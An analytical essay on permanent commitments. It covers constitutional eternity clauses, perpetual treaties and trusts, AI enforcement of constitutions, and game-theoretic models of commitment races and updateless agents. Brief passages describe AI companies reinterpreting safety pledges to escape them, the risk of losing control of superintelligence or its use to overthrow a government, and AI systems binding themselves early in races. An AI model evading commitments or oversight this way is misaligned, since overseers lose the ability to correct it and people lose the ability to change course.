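Governments have long tried to bind their successors, most explicitly through eternity clauses, which declare part of a constitution unamendable. These clauses have become much more common. According to Yaniv Roznai's *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (2017), they appear in 17 percent of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27 percent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53 percent of those from 1989 to 2013. His wider study covers 742 constitutions.

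Most constitutions do not last long enough for an eternity clause to matter much. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) reports that only half last more than nineteen years. An earlier version, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), counts 792 constitutional systems across nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of these and suspended 82, so about three-quarters had ended. France's 1791 constitution, which ruled out amendments for ten years, lasted little more than one year.

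The lifespans of constitutions differ widely by region. Jones, in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025), finds that the 289 constitutions of Latin America and the Caribbean lasted 15 years on average, while the 95 of Western Europe, the United States and Canada lasted 43. These averages include constitutions still in force, so they understate full lifespans.

Constitutions become only modestly safer with age. According to *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, a blog post by one of the book's authors, the yearly risk that a constitution ends peaks at about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. A constitution that faced the peak risk every year would still have about a 60 percent chance of reaching age nineteen, but these rates are far too high for permanence. At a steady 2 percent a year, a constitution has a 13 percent chance of lasting another century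 and about 1 chance in 600 million of lasting another thousand years.

What a constitution protects can outlast the constitution. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, against 0.98 between versions before and after a year of amendments. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, mostly under authoritarian rule. Chile, by contrast, became a democracy under the constitution that General Pinochet had commissioned in 1980, though with significant amendments. Counting constitutions can therefore make a political order look more fragile or more durable than it is.

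### Why constitutions end

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids. The leader can try to have the text amended or reinterpreted, or can suspend or replace it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments past hostile legislatures, so each oversaw the writing of a new constitution that extended the presidential term, Fujimori in 1993 and Chávez in 1999.

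No outside power enforces a constitution, just as none enforces the promises of Hobbes's sovereign, and constitutional judges command no troops. Enforcement depends on citizens or, more often, on members of the elite. They would all gain by resisting a lawless leader together, but anyone who resists alone suffers for it and changes nothing, so each has a reason to give in. A written text helps because everyone can use it to recognize a violation, which makes each person more confident that others will resist too. A leader who expects that resistance may decide not to violate the constitution.

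Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend and when the public takes part in making them. The first finding is what we would expect if leaders abolish constitutions that stand in their way. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, a study of Latin America, similarly argues that countries tend to replace a constitution when they cannot adapt it through amendments or judicial interpretation. But the written amendment procedure is only part of the explanation, because it is a poor guide to how often a country actually amends its constitution.

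Norway's constitution of 1814 is an example of a text that has lasted by changing. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton credit its survival to its flexibility, and that only 14 of 900 national constitutions have reached the age of 100. That figure exaggerates how fragile constitutions are, because those adopted after 1914 could not have reached 100 by 2014. Norway's constitution does have an eternity clause, which forbids amendments that contradict its principles or spirit, but the clause is vague, and parliament has amended the rest of the text hundreds of times.

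### What became of eternity clauses

#### The United States

The United States adopted its present constitution by breaking a commitment that was supposed to be permanent. The Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, declared the union perpetual and required every state to agree to any change. The delegates who met in 1787 to revise them instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it.

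Article V of that constitution placed two limits on amendments. The first protected the import of enslaved people, along with a rule about taxes, until 1808. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the earliest date the constitution allowed. Under the second, which has no end date and is still in force, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, and the ratio is now nearly 70 to 1. The equal-vote rule has survived this change partly because the states that benefit most from it can veto its removal.

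In 1861, hoping to keep the slave states in the Union, Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently denied Congress the power to abolish slavery. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Roznai argues that the Corwin Amendment would not have been permanent even if the states had ratified it, because whoever has the power to pass an amendment can also repeal it.

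#### Germany

The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, passed with the two-thirds majority that the Weimar constitution required for amendments. The Nazis then ignored that constitution without formally repealing it. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was meant to make a legal path to dictatorship impossible. Its Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect human dignity, democracy, the rule of law or the division of the country into federal states.

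The article is still in force, and no court has ever found that an amendment violated it, partly because the Federal Constitutional Court has read it narrowly. In 1970 the court upheld an amendment that let the state tap telephones without review by ordinary judges, although three of the court's judges thought it violated the article. In 2009, however, the court relied on Article 79(3) to limit how much power Germany could transfer to the European Union.

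Under its last article, the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether that constitution would have to respect the principles in Article 79(3).

#### Portugal

Portugal adopted its 1976 constitution two years after a left-wing military coup ended a long dictatorship. One article listed principles that no amendment could change, including collective ownership of the means of production. By 1989 Portugal had joined the European Economic Community and its main parties wanted to privatize state companies, so parliament amended the list to remove that principle. According to Roznai, nobody asked a court to decide whether the amendment was valid.

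The Portuguese parliament could do this because the article protected the principles on the list but did not expressly protect itself. Some lawyers think a parliament may always remove such a clause first and then change what it protected. Others think it can do both at once. Roznai calls both methods a way of cheating the constitution, and thinks courts should treat every eternity clause as protecting itself. But even an eternity clause that parliament can remove adds a step to the process, forces a public debate and may discourage people from trying to change what it protects.

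#### Honduras

Honduras's 1982 constitution banned presidents from ever serving again, and made both the ban and the article protecting it unamendable. Protecting that article avoided the loophole in Portugal's constitution. Any official who even proposed lifting the ban would immediately lose their post and be barred from public office for ten years. In 2009 the army expelled President Manuel Zelaya after he tried to hold a poll about a constituent assembly, which his opponents saw as a plan to stay in power.

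In April 2015 the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber set the ban aside, holding that it violated rights such as political participation and free expression. Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges in 2012. Hernández was the country's president by 2015, and he won a disputed re-election in 2017. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that there is no human right to indefinite re-election, which undermined the ruling's reasoning.

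The drafters of the Honduran constitution tried to guard against amendment by threatening anyone who proposed it. But they let judges decide what the text allowed, and politicians could replace those judges. AI companies that interpret their own safety pledges have also used reinterpretation to escape their commitments, and much more easily.

#### India

India's constitution contains no eternity clause, but its Supreme Court created one in 1973. In *Kesavananda Bharati*, it held by seven votes to six that parliament could amend any part of the constitution but not alter its "basic structure". *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* notes that the court decides what belongs to this structure as cases arise, and that Colombia's constitutional court has developed a similar doctrine. As Roznai explains it, both courts reason that the power to amend a constitution does not include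 the power to replace it, and that removing its basic principles amounts to replacing it.

Indira Gandhi's government responded in 1976 with an amendment declaring that no court could question any amendment. The Supreme Court struck that down in 1980. In 2015 it also struck down an amendment that would have given politicians a role in choosing judges. The doctrine has lasted more than fifty years, while parliament has amended the constitution about 75 times, so a limit made by judges can be firmer than a written one. But the doctrine also gives judges great power, including power to protect their own position.

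Courts can lose the power to strike down constitutional amendments. In 2019 Slovakia's constitutional court became the first in Europe to strike down an amendment based on an unwritten core of the constitution. The next year parliament amended the constitution to bar the court from reviewing amendments. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government added an eternity clause in 2011 that covered much of the constitution. Protesters drove her from power in August 2024, and that December the High Court struck down the clause.

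### Perpetual treaties and perpetual trusts

Rulers used to promise each other permanent peace. In 532 the Byzantine and Persian empires agreed on an "Eternal Peace", which ended when Persia invaded in 540. England and Scotland signed a Treaty of Perpetual Peace in 1502 and asked the Pope to excommunicate whichever king broke it. James IV of Scotland invaded England in 1513 because France, an older ally, had called on him for help. A perpetual peace between France and the Swiss, made in 1516, lasted until French troops invaded Switzerland in 1798.

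Most modern treaties expire after a set term or let members withdraw after giving notice. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains these provisions as a way for states to cope with uncertainty about how an agreement will turn out. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argues that an exit clause can also make states willing to accept more demanding obligations, because they can leave if the treaty goes badly.

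The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combines an unlimited term with a right to leave. It took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Any member can still withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. No other state left in the first fifty years, so the right to withdraw did not lead to the treaty's collapse.

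The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the United Nations replied that it could not do so unless all the other members agreed. North Korea remains a member, but this has not made it respect the rights in the covenant. A commitment can therefore be legally irrevocable and still have almost no influence on what its maker does.

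Private landowners in England also tried to control the distant future, using wills and settlements that dictated who would own family land for generations. From the late seventeenth century, judges limited this with the rule against perpetuities. Under the traditional rule, a future claim to property is void unless it is certain either to take effect or to fail within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the owner created it. A gift to "my first descendant to become a doctor" fails, since that descendant might not be born for centuries. This limits an owner's control to roughly a hundred years. Charities may last indefinitely, but courts can redirect their money when the original purpose becomes impossible.

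South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and many other American states have since abolished or relaxed it, largely to attract the business of managing family trusts. In 2009, England set a fixed limit of 125 years for new trusts. A wealthy American family whose own state keeps the rule can set up its trust in another state. Laws that limit permanent commitments are hard to maintain if people who want to make them can go elsewhere.

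### Whether the dead may bind the living

The *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), written from revolutionary Paris, argued that no generation has the right to bind the next. Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it yields but may not burden it for later generations. He compared generations to independent nations, with no authority above them to enforce the debts of the dead.

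Jefferson then calculated how long a generation's authority lasts. Using a French table of deaths by age, he worked out that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire after that time, because most of the adults who could have agreed to it would be dead. By coincidence, about half of all constitutions end within 19 years.

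He also considered the objection that the living are free anyway because they can repeal what they dislike. He replied that this would be true only if the majority always got its way. In practice, he argued, factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and representation is unequal, so a law that expires is much easier to control than one that needs repealing.

Madison answered in February 1790. He argued that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living owe something in return for what they inherit, a point Wurman emphasizes in *The Earth Belongs to the Living*. The debts of the American Revolution, for instance, had paid for a benefit that later generations would enjoy. Madison also feared that a constitution with an expiry date would never gain the respect that comes with age, and that the country might have no government when the date arrived. He thought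 the living consent to old laws by leaving them in place.

This last argument works only for laws that the living could repeal. Leaving a law in place shows consent only if there was a real chance to repeal it, and an eternity clause is meant to remove that chance. Madison's point about improvements is also weaker for such clauses. Gratitude for a working constitution may be a reason to keep most of it, but it hardly obliges anyone to keep Wyoming and California equally represented in the Senate permanently.

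The political theorist Stephen Holmes offered a stronger defence of binding later generations in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He argued that constitutional rules enable people to act as well as restricting them, much as the rules of grammar enable them to speak. A majority that had to settle how to vote before every vote could decide very little. Inherited rules about elections and free speech let people govern themselves and change their minds later. Holmes's argument supports rules that keep later choices possible much more than rules that settle what people must choose, such as Portugal's commitment to collective ownership.

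Roznai, in *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, accepts that eternity clauses increase the power of the dead over the living, give judges great power, and may push people who want change towards revolution. He answers with an old French distinction between the people's power to make a constitution and the limited power to amend one, which they delegate to a parliament. On this view, an eternity clause binds only parliament. The people keep the right to adopt a new constitution, and the clause stops anyone else from making that decision for them. This defence assumes that the people can, in practice, adopt a new constitution.

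Jefferson's argument also ties how long a law should last to how long people live, which could change. If people lived much longer, his 19-year limit would become much longer too. If medicine ended ageing, most of the people who made a constitution might never die, and his rule would set no limit. People born later would have just as much reason to complain, which suggests that the problem is their lack of a say, not the lawmakers' deaths.

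### Gaps in the historical record

Historical evidence can show that a commitment has failed but not that one is permanent, because even the oldest surviving commitment could still fail. The record contains no society that a commitment has locked in for good. But if a commitment had locked in every society, nobody would be free to compare constitutions, so the absence of a permanent order so far is weaker evidence against the possibility of one than it seems.

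Famous cases also give a distorted picture, because historians pay more attention to a broken "eternal peace" than to a treaty that keeps working. England and Portugal promised each other perpetual friendship in 1386, and both countries still treat the alliance as valid, although Spanish rule over Portugal interrupted it from 1580 to 1640.

An eternity clause may work by deterring people from even proposing the amendment it forbids, so court rulings are weak evidence of how much Germany's Article 79(3) has achieved. The countries that adopt such clauses are also not a random sample. Germany, Portugal and Honduras all wrote theirs after periods of dictatorship or military rule, when they had reason to fear a relapse. If constitutions with eternity clauses turned out not to last as long as others, the clauses might not be the cause.

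### Which failures an AI enforcer would prevent

An AI enforcer could be the outside guarantor that constitutions lack. It would block some, but not all, of the ways that commitments meant to be permanent have ended.

| How the commitment ended | Example | Would an AI enforcer prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A leader or assembly replaced the whole order | Brazil in 1937 | Yes, if the leader could not act without it |
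| Parliament amended the clause itself | Portugal in 1989 | Yes, if its instructions covered the clause |
| Judges reinterpreted the text | Honduras in 2015 | Only if it decided for itself what the text meant |
| A foreign power conquered the country | France in 1940 | Only if no rival was stronger |
| Those in power ignored it | Germany after 1933 | Yes |

In 1884, the French parliament added a clause to the constitution that barred any amendment to the republican form of government. The clause held until 1940, when Germany defeated France and parliament gave Marshal Pétain the power to write a new constitution. The French restored the clause after the war, and it is still in force.

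Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, writing for Forethought, group the past causes of instability into foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies or social changes that favour different values, and rebellion from within. These causes explain why people came to want a change, while the table shows how they achieved it. Portugal's parliament, for example, removed collective ownership by amendment because opinion had shifted and the country had joined a market of capitalist states.

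AI enforcement is most effective against rebellion and leaders who break the rules. AI soldiers and officials loyal to Brazil's 1934 constitution would have ignored Vargas's declaration in 1937. Citizens would not have needed to resist, so their fear of resisting alone would not have mattered.

AI systems also do not have to age, though how much this matters is uncertain. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both may be right. Most dictators lose power for other reasons before they grow old, but where a party has eliminated those dangers, the leader's death is the main remaining opportunity for change.

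Reinterpretation is harder to prevent. Nobody can ask the drafters of the Basic Law what they would have thought about the European Union. Forethought suggests that founders could discuss many difficult cases with an AI, which would then preserve a detailed understanding of what they wanted. For each new question, an institution could start several fresh copies of this AI, brief each one differently and compare their answers. That would stop a president from getting the answer he wanted by replacing the judges. But the founders would have had no view on some later questions, and the copies' answers to those might depend on how somebody explained the question to them.

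Foreign influence would remain as long as there were independent countries. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because other states defeated it, and an AI enforcer loyal to Hitler could have saved it only by making Germany stronger than its enemies. Other countries can also change a society without attacking it. Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system when they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan had almost entirely suppressed the use of guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Forethought concludes that such pressures would disappear only under a world government or something like it.

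An AI enforcer would also have to decide whether a new constitution is legitimate. Roznai defends eternity clauses by arguing that the people can always adopt a new constitution. An enforcer that ignored such a decision would take away the freedom on which his defence depends. But if it accepted every decision that seemed to come from the people, a leader could imitate Fujimori and Chávez and organize a new constitution that removed unwanted limits. The enforcer's builders would have to specify in advance how a genuine decision of the people differs from a staged one, and lawyers have not agreed on an answer in more than two centuries.

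Removing most causes of failure would not be enough to make a commitment last for a very long time. Suppose a constitution faces a 2 percent risk of ending each year, and AI enforcement eliminates 90 percent of that risk. It would then have only about a 14 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If enforcement eliminated 99 percent of the risk, the chance would be about 82 percent. The lifespan of an AI-enforced constitution would therefore depend mostly on the few dangers the enforcer could not remove, which would likely include a powerful rival.

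## What is lost by committing before reflection

An AI that enforced a constitution for a thousand years would preserve the founders' mistakes for just as long. The founders might have found some of those mistakes by thinking longer before committing. But a rival could have acted in the meantime, and thinking longer does not always improve judgment.

### The value of waiting

The standard analysis of irreversible choices comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, writing in the same year, identified an extra value in not yet taking a step that nobody can undo. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the argument in its simplest form. A government can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. If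 it develops the land, it has to live with the result. If it leaves the land alone, it will learn what preservation and development are each worth, and can then choose the better one. The option value is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where P and D are the later benefits of preservation and development, and E stands for the expected value. The first term is the value of choosing after learning, and the second is the value of choosing now on the best available estimate. The first term is never smaller, because somebody who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made anyway.

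Suppose a government has to choose between two policies for its AI systems, one with a 60 percent chance of being right and the other with a 40 percent chance. The right policy is worth 100 units and the wrong one nothing, and the government will learn which is right if it waits. Committing now to the likelier policy is worth 60 units on average and waiting is worth 100, so the option value of waiting is 40 units, even if the government is indifferent to risk.

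Waiting for evidence gains nothing if the evidence is too weak to change the decision. If it pointed to the right policy only 55 percent of the time, the government would still prefer the first policy whatever the evidence showed. Waiting also loses the good the policy would do in the meantime. If acting now brought an extra 50 units of benefit before the evidence arrived, the government should act.

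### When a rival may act first

The government in this example can take as long as it likes. Now suppose that a rival binds itself first with probability *h* and leaves the government only 20 units. Waiting is then worth 100(1−*h*) + 20*h*, or 100 − 80*h*. Committing now is still worth 60, so waiting is better only when *h* is below 0.5.

This limits how long the government should reflect. If the rival has a 5 percent chance of binding itself in any given month, *h* passes 50 percent after about 13.5 months. Two years of study would raise *h* to 71 percent, and the government would do better to guess. If AI advisers could finish the same study in three months, *h* would be 14 percent and waiting would be worth almost 89 units.

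Economists have studied the same pressure among firms. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) consider two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. As long as adopting first pays more than adopting second, each firm wants to adopt just before the other. The first adoption therefore moves earlier until the advantage of going first is gone and both firms earn the same. Fudenberg and Tirole found that this equality does not generally hold for more than two firms.

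Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) found that competition drastically reduces the value of waiting. A firm without competitors should wait until an investment promises a large profit, whereas competing firms invest when they expect to do little better than break even. Back and Paulsen's *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games* (2009) pointed out that Grenadier's firms follow plans that ignore what their rivals have done so far. If firms can react to each other, any of them could gain by investing before the rest. Back and Paulsen describe an equilibrium for such firms in which the option to delay is worth nothing.

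A state that binds other people to a policy it has barely examined imposes losses on them as well as on itself, unlike a firm that invests too early, which mostly wastes its own money. The state has no reason to count other people's losses when it decides how long to wait before committing.

### Waiting as a problem of trust

A real rival faces the same choice, though so far we have treated it as a fixed risk. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to reflect or commit at once. If both reflect, both find the right policy and each gets 100. If both commit at once, each expects 30, because their commitments may clash as well as being wrong. If only one commits at once, it expects 60 and the other gets 20.

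| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 100, 100 | 20, 60 |
| **A rushes** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

A does best by making the same choice as B. If B waits, A gets 100 units by waiting and 60 by rushing, and if B rushes, A gets 20 by waiting and 30 by rushing. It is therefore stable for both sides to wait or for both to rush, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other. A should wait if it thinks B is more than 20 percent likely to wait. This threshold is lower than the earlier one of 50 percent because rushing no longer guarantees A 60 units when B may rush too.

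In a true race, each side does better by rushing even if its rival waits. Suppose the side that binds itself first can also seize resources, so that rushing while the other waits is worth 110 instead of 60. A and B then each do better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and each ends up with 30. In the division game, two sides with unreliable commitment devices have the same incentive to rush, and both end up worse off than if they had waited.

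The two situations need different remedies. When trust is the only problem, A just has to convince B that A will wait, because B then wants to wait too. In a true race, B would learn from this only that it can safely rush, so the remedy has to make rushing impossible or unattractive.

#### What decides which situation obtains

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the United States and China face a problem of trust over superintelligence. A country would race to build it only if it expected a decisive military advantage. But a rival could attack to prevent such a powerful weapon from being finished. Its makers could also lose control of it, or the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Each country should therefore prefer that nobody build it. In the paper's example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both abstain, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build and 0 if it alone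 abstains.

These numbers illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it, since a government that valued building alone at 11 would be in a true race. *The Manhattan Trap* also gives an example in which the United States builds superintelligence because it distrusts China. It thinks that building carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build, which it considers as bad as losing control. It would have abstained if it had put China's chance below 10 percent.

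*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would pause work on superintelligence, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that hurts both. In a simplified version, suppose the states are equally capable, a safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a state that races against a pausing rival is sure to finish first. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is the harm from a catastrophe. Racing against a pausing rival is therefore better only if *C* is below about 2.3. If the winner shares enough of the benefits that losing is worth 0.3, the threshold falls to about 1.3.

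In the full model, a pause is also easier to sustain when states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. Racing is most tempting when states are almost level. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the weaker one gambles on overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues stress that a state acts on the cost it perceives, and they cite open letters and polls as signs that the perceived cost is rising. However, those sources record the views of researchers and the public, not those of the governments that would have to pause.

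The argument for a trust problem is strongest when haste endangers the actor who rushes. An uncontrolled superintelligence, for example, would threaten its builder too. But if A hurriedly binds B to a treaty that gives A most of the resources in space, A's mistake would mostly harm B and people not yet born. Such a commitment is therefore more likely to produce a true race.

#### How a race can begin late and spread backwards

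Two sides may be right to trust each other to wait at first, yet one may still have a reason to rush later. According to *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015), two firms can both delay in equilibrium if investing together later pays at least as much as investing first at any earlier time. This condition is stricter than neither firm having a reason to rush today.

Suppose that if A or B commits while the other is still waiting, it gets a bonus of 15 units. At the start, when each side is 60 percent sure of the right policy, committing first is worth 75 and waiting together until the end is worth 100. Halfway through, each is 90 percent sure, and committing first is worth 105. Committing first leaves the other side with 20, so if B expects A to commit at the halfway point, B will want to commit just before. A can foresee this and commit earlier still. This can continue back to the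 first day, although neither side would have wanted to commit then if it had trusted the other to wait until the end.

A small first-mover bonus is most dangerous when the sides have nearly finished reflecting, because they have little left to learn by waiting. An agreement to wait would have to hold until then to be worth much.

### Considerations nobody has thought of

The government in the example knows which two policies might be right, but real actors may not have thought of the most important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin call this unawareness in *Open-minded updatelessness*, and compare it to playing a board game and discovering a crucial rule partway through. They worry that an early AGI in a commitment race might bind itself before imagining, for example, what its rivals would consider fair.

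Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that reflection would reveal a third policy worth 300 units. This would raise the value of waiting without a rival from 100 to 120 units. A government that had never imagined such a policy could not include it in the calculation, so it would underestimate what it lost by committing. It could still roughly adjust for this by checking how often its earlier plans had overlooked something important.

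The government might also have failed to imagine a danger that comes from waiting, so unawareness does not always favour delay. But a government that had not bound itself could at least respond to either kind of surprise once it appeared, as long as it still had the power to act.

### Settling every choice in advance

An updateless agent is an extreme case of early commitment. It follows the policy that looked best before it learned its situation. If twenty yes-or-no facts could affect what the agent does, they can combine in more than a million ways, and the policy fixes the agent's response to each combination based on what it believed at the start.

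A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows the attraction of committing early. Somebody who can predict your behaviour perfectly tosses a coin. On tails, they ask you for $100. On heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being the kind of person who pays is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying only loses you $100, so most people would be tempted to refuse, but an updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that looked best before the toss.

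*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a variant in which the predictor returns every week with the same offer about the same toss. An updateless agent keeps paying, so after a hundred weeks it has spent $10,000 for the sake of a result it has known all along did not happen.

The same essay describes a worse problem: far-fetched possibilities can permanently determine how an updateless agent behaves. Suppose an agent initially gives a 50 percent chance to being in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone who does *not* behave updatelessly. Even after finding itself on Earth, it will behave as the lizards would have wanted, because that was the best policy before it knew where it was. The agent cannot avoid the problem simply by starting with fewer such possibilities, because it needs to start with many to learn which world it is in.

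#### Does updatelessness prevent learning?

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto disputes that updatelessness solves commitment races, even though an agent that has already settled its policy may seem immune to pressure from a rival's later commitment. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about a rival can avoid a disastrous clash, but the rival may exploit that dependence. Ignoring the information prevents this exploitation but may lead to a clash.

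Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they learn whatever they can and respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide, before learning much, which information should affect which actions. Agents that start with different beliefs will decide this differently and may then clash, just as agents with different standards of fairness do.

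A reader suggested that agents could be updateless about what they observe while staying free to change their minds about anything they work out by thinking. Thinking clearly would then never put them at a disadvantage by their own standards. Soto replied that other agents might not follow this rule, and some might bind themselves early to exploit those that did.

Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will automatically solve the problem. A better Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents may find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to take a little more than their share. Yudkowsky may be right that cooperation improves faster, but neither has a proof, so an AI that bound itself early would risk being wrong about this.

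#### Changing the starting point

Macé and colleagues propose open-minded updatelessness as a compromise. When an open-minded updateless agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what probability it should have assigned to that possibility at the start, and follows the policy it should have chosen at that point, whereas a closed-minded agent keeps to its original policy.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict what she will do. Alice plans never to swerve, expecting the other driver to foresee this and swerve first. But the other driver keeps coming, and Alice considers for the first time that some drivers may be crazy and never swerve. She would lose 10 units in a crash and 1 by swerving. Under a policy of never swerving, her expected loss is 10 times the chance that the driver is crazy, so she should swerve if she now thinks she should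 have put that chance above 10 percent from the beginning.

An open-minded agent can be exploited. A sane driver who foresees Alice's change of mind can keep coming just to make her think of crazy drivers. She then loses 1 unit, but would have lost nothing under her original plan. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always avoid this kind of exploitation and also always follow the policy that is best under its revised beliefs, and they prefer following the best policy.

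An open-minded agent can still bargain hard. Suppose A demands 80 units in the division game, and every ordinary rival can predict A's policy. If A never gives way, it gets 80 against ordinary rivals and nothing against those that are bound whatever its policy. If it gives way to any rival that seems bound, ordinary rivals will bind themselves too, and A will always get 20. A should therefore give way only if it thinks more than 75 percent of rivals are bound whatever its policy.

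An agent might still choose to rule out later revision. Macé and colleagues note that a fixed policy takes fewer resources to run and is easier for others to predict, which can make it a more effective commitment. An agent may also fear that further revision would lead it to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* offers another reason to stay open to revision. Suppose the builders of an AI system have narrowed the choice of its starting beliefs to two candidates, and the AI could work out which one they would endorse. If it is updateless about this question, it will keep compromising between the two even after it finds the answer. People are similarly still working out which starting beliefs they endorse, and fixing all their later choices by today's beliefs would cut that work short.

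### Whether reflection is worth waiting for

Reflection might not lead to the right answer, although the case for waiting has so far assumed that it does. People who start with different values may reflect sincerely and end up further apart. The arguments they happen to hear first may determine what they conclude, and a skilled persuader, human or AI, could choose those arguments for them. After years of reflection, A and B might then have the same conflict and be more convinced of their positions.

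The table shows how these doubts change the original calculation. Each cell gives the highest chance of being forestalled, *h*, at which waiting is at least as good as committing now.

| How sure the government is now | Reflection is always right | Right 90 percent of the time | Right 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60 percent** | 50 percent | 43 percent | 33 percent |
| **80 percent** | 25 percent | 14 percent | Waiting gains nothing |
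| **95 percent** | 6 percent | Waiting gains nothing | Waiting gains nothing |

Doubts about reflection can also cause a race that trust would not prevent. With the 15-unit bonus, rushing at the start is worth 75 units if the rival waits. If B thinks reflection has less than a 75 percent chance of finding the right policy, B will rush even if it fully trusts A to wait. A then has to rush too, however much A believes in reflection.

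Doubts about one's later judgment justify binding oneself early only if there is some reason to trust one's present judgment more, as in Verbeek's examples. The people most eager to act at once may have heard the fewest objections.

The option-value argument assumes that leaving the land alone keeps both choices open, but delay can also remove options. A society that postpones protecting a good value may lose it, because its citizens gradually stop caring or a leader who never shared it comes to power. Delay can also rule out some bargains, since rivals can insure each other only while neither knows who will win. So *h* should include every way of losing the chance to choose well, whether or not a rival causes it.

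Actors can also wait too long for selfish reasons. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, study two firms that could enter a new market, where the second to enter pays less because it learns from the first one's mistakes. Their example is the ulcer drug Zantac, a successful latecomer. In the model, each firm holds back, hoping the other will go first, and both enter later than would be best for them together. Countries could delay useful AI rules in the same way if the first to adopt them would bear the burden of discovering which ones work.

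The case for binding early is strongest when people have already examined a value well and could easily lose it. When West Germany adopted its Basic Law, four years after the end of a dictatorship, it had good reason not to wait for further study. In the table, a government that is 95 percent sure of its policy should commit at once if waiting carries more than about a 6 percent risk of losing the chance.

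That figure holds only if the government's confidence is justified. A government that feels 95 percent sure but is right only 60 percent of the time should use the first row and accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The supporters of the Corwin Amendment were ready to make slavery permanent four years before the country abolished it.

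## How separate commitments could fix a civilization's direction

Even if the states had ratified the Corwin Amendment, it would have bound only the United States. Other countries could still have abolished slavery and shown that a society could do without it. That safeguard fails if many actors make commitments that also keep one another from changing course. None of them has to intend this, and each commitment may look modest to the actor who makes it.

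### Commitments that depend on one another

Suppose government A will keep its nuclear retaliation automated for as long as government B does, B for as long as government C does, and C for as long as A does. Each can truthfully say that it is willing to dismantle its system, but none will go first, so all three systems stay in place until the governments act together.

AI-enforced treaties, like those Forethought describes, can become entangled in the same way. Suppose a treaty caps the size of A's and B's armies, and B later promises C that it will never exceed that cap. A and B can then no longer raise the cap without the consent of C, which never signed the treaty.

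Economists have studied a milder version of this problem in markets. Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* describes how customers can get stuck with an early choice when products are incompatible, because switching is costly and a product is worth more when others use it too. Suppose ten countries share a legal standard for what AI systems may own, and each country gains 10 units for every other country that uses the same standard. They then discover a better standard, worth an extra 30 units to each country that adopts it. A country that switches alone gains those 30 units but loses the 90 it got from sharing a standard with the other nine.

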